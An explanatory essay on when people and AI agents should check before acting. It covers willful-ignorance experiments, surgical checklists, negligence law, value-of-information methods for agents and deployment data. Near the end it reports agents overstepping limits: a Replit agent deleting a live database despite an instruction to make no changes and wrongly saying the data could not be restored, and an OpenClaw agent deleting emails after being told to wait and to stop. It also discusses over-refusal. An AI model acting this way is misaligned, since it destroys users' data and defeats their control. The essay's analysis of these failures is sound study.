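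To separate the motives, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people make several kinds of choice. When the choice set their own money against a charity's, 22.5% did not look at the hidden information. When they divided money between two charities, and so had nothing to gain, 20.4% did not look. Even when the information would show that one option was simply better, 13.5% left it hidden.

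Only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake clearly fitted the pattern of seeking an excuse. They checked the consequences in the other situations, and they gave generously when they knew the consequences but not when they could avoid knowing. Many of the others seem to have been inattentive or reluctant to face a hard choice. This weakens the case that people are secretly selfish, but not the case for rules that require checking, because a partner who gets $1 instead of $5 loses the same amount whether the chooser was inattentive or seeking an excuse.

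### What such games leave open

The games are a poor guide to how often people neglect to inquire in ordinary life. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies that used this kind of game. Small changes to the screen can greatly affect this share. In one experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it.

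The stakes are also a few dollars that neither player had before, and the partner is a stranger, whereas a surgeon who skips a check can injure someone, and colleagues may notice. Because the information is free, the games can't show whether people look too little when looking takes a lot of time or money, or whether they sometimes look too much.

The games also don't show what people think they are doing. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original explanation did not separate excuses people make to others from excuses they make to themselves. Spiekermann describes another possibility, that some participants sincerely believe fairness demands less of them when they are uncertain. But they could have ended the uncertainty with a click, and Spiekermann thinks people plainly ought to inquire when it is that easy and likely to help.

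### Surgical checklists

The best-known test of a rule to check comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges used. Teams confirm them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards.

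Many health systems then adopted the checklist quickly. When Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report how often they used it, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
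|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| The four in richer countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| The four in poorer countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario results rule out a halving of deaths but are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. The observed fall could be due to chance, but if the checklist caused all of it, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, or one for every 1,700 operations. If the checklist takes two minutes, each life saved would require about 57 hours of operating-room time, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile.

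One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's teams often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. The Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Death rates fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, although Urbach and colleagues think this is largely because those cases differed from the rest.

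Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study also had a local leader, support from its management and a visit from the researchers, whereas Ontario required no formal team training. Urbach and a colleague, Justin Dimick, later debated the checklist with Haynes and Atul Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande argued that the Ontario study measured results too soon and included many minor procedures with little risk of death. They cited a 39% fall in surgical deaths in Scotland during a safety programme that emphasized the checklist, and a 22% fall at hospitals in South Carolina that completed a training programme. Urbach and Dimick replied that there was no improvement across South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme probably differ from others in many ways.

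The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit, because staff often work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them. The fall in complications did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way. At one hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure barely changed, but complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps can't explain that improvement, though better communication might.

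The evidence is stronger for checklists that trained teams actually use than for checklists that are only compulsory on paper. It doesn't settle whether rules are better than judgement, because neither study compared teams using the checklist with equally well-trained teams who decided for themselves what to check. Modern hospitals already required most of the steps, as Urbach and Dimick note. Much of what the checklist added was therefore a rule to confirm them aloud.

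### Negligence and wilful blindness

Courts use both approaches. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand treated a person as negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A check is a precaution. The foreman's sweep costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 4.5, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test.

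Weighing can also produce a rule. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma in time to save much of her sight. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 had the disease. The court held that the test was so simple and harmless that the doctors should have given it anyway. But a rule to test everyone multiplies the cost of one test by the number of patients. At $5 a test, finding one case would cost $125,000, before counting false alarms. Testing everyone might still be worthwhile, but the low price of a single test is not enough to show that it is.

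Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can treat someone as having known a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, whether or not checking would have been worth the trouble. A driver paid by a stranger to take a car across the border can't escape a smuggling conviction by choosing not to look in a suspicious compartment.

This removes much of the reward for staying ignorant. Grossman and Hua note that ignorance can still protect people from blame in experiments. Someone who never thought to look isn't wilfully blind, but may be negligent.

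### When a rule does better

A rule to check every time leads to needless checks, while people who judge each case will skip some checks they should have made. Suppose a firm has 1,000 buildings to demolish. In half of them, the chance that someone is inside is 0.005, so a sweep is worth 4.5. In the other half, the chance is 0.0001, so a sweep is worth 0.09. Each sweep costs 1, and we assume for now that foremen can judge the risk at no cost.

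| Policy | Total gain after paying for sweeps |
|---|---|
| Sweep every building | 1,295 |
| Foremen sweep all the riskier buildings and no others | 1,750 |
| Foremen miss 20% of the riskier buildings | 1,400 |
| Foremen miss 40% of the riskier buildings | 1,050 |

The rule is better if foremen miss more than 26% of the riskier buildings. If judging each building takes time and effort worth 0.2, the rule is better once they miss about 15%. If it takes 0.5, the rule is better even when foremen judge perfectly. The regress of deliberation therefore matters in practice, since deciding whether to check can use up more than skipping some checks saves.

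Evidence that people often skip valuable checks would favour a rule, especially if they gain from skipping them or seldom learn of their mistakes. The case for judgement would be stronger if the risk varied widely and people could easily recognize it. The benefit of a rule also depends on whether people actually do the checks. If a rule requires a sweep of every building, but people sign for half the sweeps without doing them, the gain from the rule falls by at least half, and managers may wrongly believe that the buildings are safe.

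The firm could test its foremen's judgement by sending inspectors to a random sample of the buildings the foremen chose not to sweep. If perfectly reliable inspections found nobody in 2,700 of them, the firm could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 900 skipped buildings had someone inside, and that the foremen were right on average to skip them. Few firms demolish that many buildings, so a good test of judgement about rare disasters may need records from a whole industry.

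For surgery, researchers could randomly assign hospitals to a compulsory checklist with training or to the same training alone, and have observers record which checks teams actually make. Urbach and colleagues thought it feasible to randomize whole groups. By 2019, one randomized trial had been published, conducted in two hospitals. It found fewer complications with the checklist but no clear reduction in deaths.

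A rule can also leave room for judgement by letting people skip a check if they record why. They then have to actively choose to skip it, and requiring an active choice reduced ignorance in Grossman's experiment. Inspectors can also use the written reasons as a list of cases to examine.

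## Whether an AI agent can calculate when to ask or explore

Unlike a foreman, a computer program can often stop to calculate the value of every possible check. Researchers have tried to build this calculation into AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. An agent told to book a flight to London may not know which airport its user prefers or how much they are willing to pay. It can ask the user, look through their past bookings, or book right away.

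### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide. The person knows whether the plan would be good for them and stops it if it wouldn't.

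Suppose an agent is considering deleting a user's old files to free up space. Deleting them is worth 10 if the user no longer needs them and −20 if they do, and the agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the user no longer needs them. Deleting the files at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent lets the user decide, it will delete the files only if the user no longer needs them, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Letting the user decide is therefore worth 4 more than deleting the files at once.

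Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. They point out that this parallels Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it can become a loss if the user makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that the user is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not they need the files.

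| Credence that the user doesn't need the files | Delete at once | Let a user who never errs decide | Gain | Error rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain it is right has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes this is sensible. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

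But the agent's confidence has to be justified. Suppose its credence is 0.98 when the evidence supports only 0.8, and the user errs 10% of the time. The agent will expect 9.4 from deleting the files and about 8.8 from asking, so it will delete them. With a credence of 0.8, it would expect 4 from deleting them and 6.8 from asking, so it should ask. In the game, a machine can be relied on to defer when it should only if its credence matches the evidence.

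### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

The off-switch game ignores the demand that questions place on a person's attention, but users soon tire of an agent that asks about everything. The idea of choosing questions by their value predates today's agents. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, an early paper on dialogue systems, applies it to an automated receptionist. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank questions about a post by how much more complete their likely answers would make the post.

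Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, have a language model estimate the probabilities that the calculation needs. Their agent repeats five steps:

1. Assign a credence to each thing the user might want.
2. Find the act with the highest expected utility on those credences.
3. For each candidate question, predict how likely each answer is and how good the best act would be after it.
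4. Average over the answers, then subtract the expected utility of acting now and the cost to the user of answering.
5. If the best question has a positive value after these subtractions, ask it and start again with the answer. Otherwise, act.

A common alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold such as 90%, ignores what is at stake. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%. If a correct answer is worth 1, the question is worth 0.1, and if a correct answer is worth 10, the question is worth 1. If asking has a downside of 0.2 on the same scale, the agent should ask only in the second case, but with a 90% threshold it would ask in both.

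Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. In the third domain, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given their previous choices. In the fourth, it shopped online after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the user's request.

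The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table gives some of Gemini's average scores in the guessing games.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

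The test is demanding because the researchers tried nine settings of the alternatives at each cost and reported the best. But the negative score in the last row suggests that the agent overestimated what it would learn, since an agent that asked only questions worth more than they cost would do at least as well, on average, as one that never asked. Dong and colleagues found that the models' credences were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter most.

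The method needs no confidence threshold, but someone still has to set the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues gave a correct diagnosis a value of 10 and a correct animal guess a value of 1, and applied the same penalty to every question. These values are adequate for comparing methods, but a developer can't use them to decide how often an agent should interrupt a real patient, who might value a correct diagnosis far more than ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

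*Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri et al., 2025) deals with the parameters that an agent must fill in before using a tool. A flight search, for example, may need a date, an airport and a cabin class. If the agent keeps track of which parameters are uncertain, it can ask about the date, which changes every result, and guess the cabin class from past bookings. In the paper's benchmark, simulated users make clear, ambiguous and impossible requests. Asking about a missing parameter has no value when the request is impossible, because no answer would make the request possible.

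### When the user can correct a mistake

An agent can also learn what a user wants by acting on its first guess and letting them correct it. Suppose that guess is right 60% of the time, and the burden on the user is 1 for answering a question and 2 for correcting a bad draft. Asking first always imposes a burden of 1, while drafting first imposes an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent should draft. But if it is about to send an email, and a wrong guess would impose a burden of 20, the average is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it should ask.

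*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes possible corrections in the calculation. Its method, REVOIR, builds on the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine and a person share a goal that only the person fully knows. In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

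Better questions probably don't explain all of this improvement. REVOIR also generates several possible actions and scores each against the different things the user might want, which could help even an agent that never asks questions.

When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and they asked fewer questions when the researchers had them reason for longer. Perhaps extra reasoning makes one interpretation of a request seem more certain than it is, but the experiments don't establish why.

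### Searching and testing before answering

Agents can often find something out without interrupting anyone, but searches and tests take time and money. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins with a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can pick a box at once or check one first, but each check reduces the prize to a fixed fraction of its value. The best policy is to pick a box as soon as the probability that it holds the prize exceeds that fraction, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

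Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each check leaves 80% of the prize. Picking the first box at once is worth 0.6. If the agent checks it instead, it finds the prize 60% of the time and gets 0.8. Otherwise, the second box's probability rises to 0.75. This is below the 0.8 that another check would leave, so the agent checks that box too, after which it knows where the prize is and gets 0.64. Checking is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736. If each check left only half the prize, the agent should pick the first box at once.

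Qwen3-8B, a small language model, followed the best policy in 23 of 100 such puzzles when it wasn't given the probabilities and in 94 when it was. Nobody can apply the policy without knowing the probabilities, so the low score isn't surprising. But the result with them shows that even a small model can weigh costs against uncertainty when given the right numbers.

The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks, where the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. When the model could either answer a factual question from memory or search first, telling it how likely it was to be right raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, the model had to read data files whose format it didn't know. A model trained with estimates of the likely format earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for one trained without them. The model trained without estimates always ran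 a test before trying its code, however much testing reduced its reward.

Ding and colleagues found that the model's confidence on factual questions differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. They reduced this gap to 3 points by comparing the model's past confidence with its past accuracy and adjusting for the difference.

An error of that size can reverse the decision. The model answered about 23% of the questions correctly from memory and 58% after a search. If a search reduces the reward by 40%, searching is worth 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.35, compared with 0.23 for answering from memory, so the model should search. A model that estimated its chance of being right at 85% would answer from memory instead. Correcting for overconfidence requires similar questions with known answers, which an agent may not have for an unfamiliar task.

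### Missing instructions in long tasks

In a long task, a wrong assumption can spoil many later steps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do at least partly and removed details such as which file to use. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions mattered. The benchmark has 285 tasks in office work, programming and the use of software tools. Five leading models of the time attempted them, with and without a simulated user they could question.

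On the software-tool tasks, the missing details cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 47%, and letting it ask questions raised the rate to 78%. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts and gained 32 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 63% and gained 26. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

Pu and colleagues also compare the models by their average gain per question, and GPT-5.2 often does worst. This measure can be misleading, because an agent that asks only its most valuable question will usually have the highest average, even if several more questions would have been worthwhile. The gain from the additional questions is more useful to know.

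Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a failure.

| What the model was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Extra progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 percentage points |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 percentage points |

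The busy executive's 124 questions each added progress equal to about 40% of a task, while the 142 additional questions each added about 19%. If completing a task saves the user an hour, the additional questions were worth asking as long as each took less than about 11 minutes of the user's time. Most would probably take far less. But Pu and colleagues concede that they didn't measure the burden of interruptions, which can also break someone's concentration, so we can't tell from their results which model asked the right amount.

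The simulated user was a language model that had the full instructions and answered questions about the missing part. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. also simulated their users. Real users may be away from their desks, misunderstand the question, or not know what they want until they see a draft, so these experiments probably overestimate the value of asking.

### When the answer arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of an answer changes during a task. On 84 tasks from LHAW, they gave agents the missing information at set points, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. The missing information might be a goal, such as what a report should contain, or an input, such as which data to use. The table gives the proportion of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

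| When the information arrived | Software tools, missing goal | Software tools, missing input | Programming, missing goal | Programming, missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On the software-tool tasks, learning the goal halfway through was hardly better than never learning it. Learning a missing input was worth less at first, but its value fell more slowly, perhaps because an agent can find some data by looking around but can rarely work out the purpose of a report that way.

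Gulati and colleagues report in their abstract that agents do worse when information arrives after the halfway point than when they never ask. This happened with missing inputs on the software-tool tasks, but late information still helped considerably on the programming tasks. The figures are noisy because each column covers only 18 to 28 task-model combinations. For example, programming agents did better when an input arrived slightly late than when they had it from the start, probably by chance.

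When models could choose when to ask, they tended to ask late. In 100 office-work sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with its first question coming 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But an agent that asks too early may waste the user's time on something it would soon have found for itself. A good calculation would therefore compare asking now with both asking later and never asking.

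### Choosing which experiments to run

For an agent doing research, exploring means running experiments, which can use a lot of computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The tested model describes an experiment, and a second model, the same in every test, programs it and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next. It has up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip for each of eight AI research tasks. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

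A model's score is the computing time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to match it, so a model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

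Models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation if they had seen it only once. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Although a repeat tries nothing new, it can reveal that an apparent improvement was luck before the agent spends hours building on it.

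TasteVal also makes exploration easier than it often is in practice. Its tasks come with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. Unused computing time also has no value in the test, so a model never has to decide whether another experiment is worth the computing time.

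The tasks also specify the problem, and choosing a problem may be harder for models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. The researchers could be wrong about which proposals would succeed, but the results don't show that models would choose better ones.

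### Whose interests the calculation counts

An agent with accurate credences and a good estimate of how much its questions burden users can still serve some people badly. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model an agent that has to match a user's preferences on several features, where answering a question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess. In a simplified version of their model, 90% of users want the same three features and the other 10% want the opposite of each, so one question would distinguish the groups.

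| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and assume the majority's preferences | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Ask one question | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent does better on average by never asking, so every minority user gets exactly what they don't want. With 30 features instead of three, asking would give everyone 29 and not asking would average 27, so the agent would ask.

Giving more weight to the users who do worst can justify asking more questions. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how many questions an agent should ask before guessing the rest of someone's preferences. Four questions gave the highest average utility, but asking nine or all ten was best under a strong aversion to inequality. In some versions of their theoretical model, however, an extreme aversion to inequality makes it best to ask nothing, because the questions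 burden everyone and some users will be badly served anyway.

Harm to people other than the user is easier to miss. Dong and colleagues' utilities measure only how well an act fits what the user wants. Suppose the user no longer needs some old files, so deleting them is worth 10 to the user, but there is a 10% chance that a colleague still needs them and would lose 30. Deleting the files at once has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 for the two people combined. If the agent asks the colleague first and deletes the files only if the colleague doesn't need them, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so asking is worth 2. An agent that counts only the user's interests would value the question at zero, because no answer from the colleague could change what it does.

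## Whether deployed AI agents check before they act

Developers also give their models plain-language guidance on when to ask, wait or go ahead. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in full in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both companies use these documents to shape their models, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as intended, so the guidance is only partial evidence of what agents do.

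### When to ask and when to pause

Under the constitution, Claude should try not to waste time waiting for people during long tasks. It can send a question and keep working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It should be more cautious before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This is the expected-value view of inquiry, with extra weight on irreversible steps, so an agent might draft an email without asking but should check before sending it.

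In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on their assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In effect, an agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to clean up a computer desktop, and the assistant should look at the files first and ask before deleting any.

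OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should now check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision they have already made.

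OpenAI's rule doesn't let a model act on such a prediction, even if the prediction is accurate enough that an expected-value calculation might allow it, because the decision belongs to the user. Asking is therefore partly something the model owes the user, just as Maria owes it to Mark to inquire before she concludes that he has been drinking.

Another new rule, which leaves less to judgment, says the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This protects users from an agent that is too sure that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply.

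OpenAI also lowered the rank of its general principle on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may change little in practice. A user can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but not to a colleague's files in the same folder. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The phrase "as appropriate" is little help to an agent in the hardest cases, which are often those where asking is only slightly better or worse than going ahead.

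### Caution as a failure, and the hard constraints

Anthropic also counts excessive caution as a failure. For example, Claude should not refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, or assume bad intentions on little evidence. Anthropic does not treat refusal as automatically safe, because refusing may leave someone without medical information they need. The same conclusion follows from the expected-value view, which counts the harm done by not acting.

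There are a few exceptions. Anthropic keeps a short list of hard constraints that Claude must never break, such as the one against giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Under Claude's constitution, they apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly be doing the prohibited thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be. In less clear cases, Claude should weigh the benefits and harms.

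A threshold like this can give a decision-maker a motive not to investigate, as it did for the marksman who was allowed to shoot as long as she didn't call the ski patrol. The motive is weaker here because being below the threshold doesn't give Claude permission to act. Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one in a million people asking would use the answer to cause harm.

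Asking about a person's purpose often won't settle such cases. If a chemist and a would-be poisoner both answer "for my research", the question has no value because the answer doesn't distinguish them. Asking is more useful when the honest answer contains details an impostor would struggle to supply.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in real use in late 2025 and early 2026, its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of its turns (continuous stretches of work), and experienced users about 9%.

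Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%), request passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). It may have been unable to continue without the access it requested.

Claude Code's tendency to ask more questions on harder tasks makes sense, and it suggests that Claude Code has some idea of when it is uncertain. But Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The number of questions also doesn't show whether any of them changed what the agent did.

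The interruptions give a rough idea of what the agent failed to ask. In 32% of them, or about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns at the interruption rates above, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. A question would not have prevented all of these interruptions, since an agent may have no reason to doubt a mistaken assumption. Users may also have missed some mistakes.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for confirmation before each of these would ask about once every 125 actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, but involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to see human involvement where there was none,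 so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

### Questions that people stop reading

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. If irreversible actions are as rare in Claude Code as in Anthropic's wider sample, a user has to approve about 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

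These experienced users also interrupt more often, so they seem to be replacing approval of each step with general monitoring. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The argument is sound, although Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it do more. A user can click "approve" without reading, just as a surgical team can tick its checklist without doing the checks.

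Monitoring works only if the user notices a problem before the harm is done. That may be possible when an agent spends 20 minutes writing bad code, but not when it deletes a folder in one second. It makes more sense to keep the approval step only for the few actions that can't be undone.

Other evidence suggests that agents could work with less supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October and more than 45 minutes by January. Longer turns mean fewer needless interruptions, but they also let an agent do more work based on a wrong assumption before anyone notices.

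### What the published figures leave out

None of these figures measures how often agents take destructive actions without checking first when they could have. Anthropic reports the share of actions that were irreversible and the share with a person involved, but not how many of the irreversible actions someone had checked. It can't reliably link separate requests into a session for agents that other companies build, so it may not be able to tell whether one of those agents looked at a file before deleting it.

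OpenAI has measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s. Readers can't tell from an overall score whether the failures were mostly reckless acts or needless refusals, which call for opposite remedies. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report describing examples of unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. To estimate how common such actions are, a company would also have to count the occasions when nothing went wrong.

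Developers could estimate how often deployed agents check before they act by sampling sessions that contain a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider. Reviewers would record whether the agent had checked, what the check would have involved, and whether it could have changed the agent's decision. They would also need to sample the questions that agents did ask and count how many of the answers changed what the agent did. Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users would want is one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development, and that it depends on agents knowing when to stop and ask.

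### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

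Asking Lemkin would have taken one message, and his instructions had already made clear that the agent needed his permission. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable, but if the database did appear empty, the agent had reason to investigate before running a command that could erase it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which protects users even if the agent doesn't check.

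The second case occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything. It started deleting emails anyway and kept going after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer.

Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She thought her real inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, so the agent had condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. If so, her trial could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to cause it.

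Yue had asked the agent for a list of proposed deletions, which she could have reviewed in a few minutes. Even if the agent had lost her instruction to wait, deleting someone's emails in bulk clearly calls for confirmation. In both incidents, the user had already decided that the agent should check, so the agent didn't need to estimate whether checking was worthwhile. A confirmation step built into the email program or the database would have worked even if the agent had forgotten its instructions.

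### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents increasingly work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams often check less than a single agent does, even though they have more agents to notice a problem. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, which had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

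In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

The agents could not achieve both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445, but the budget covered only 14, half of those with sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation. The safety score there was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

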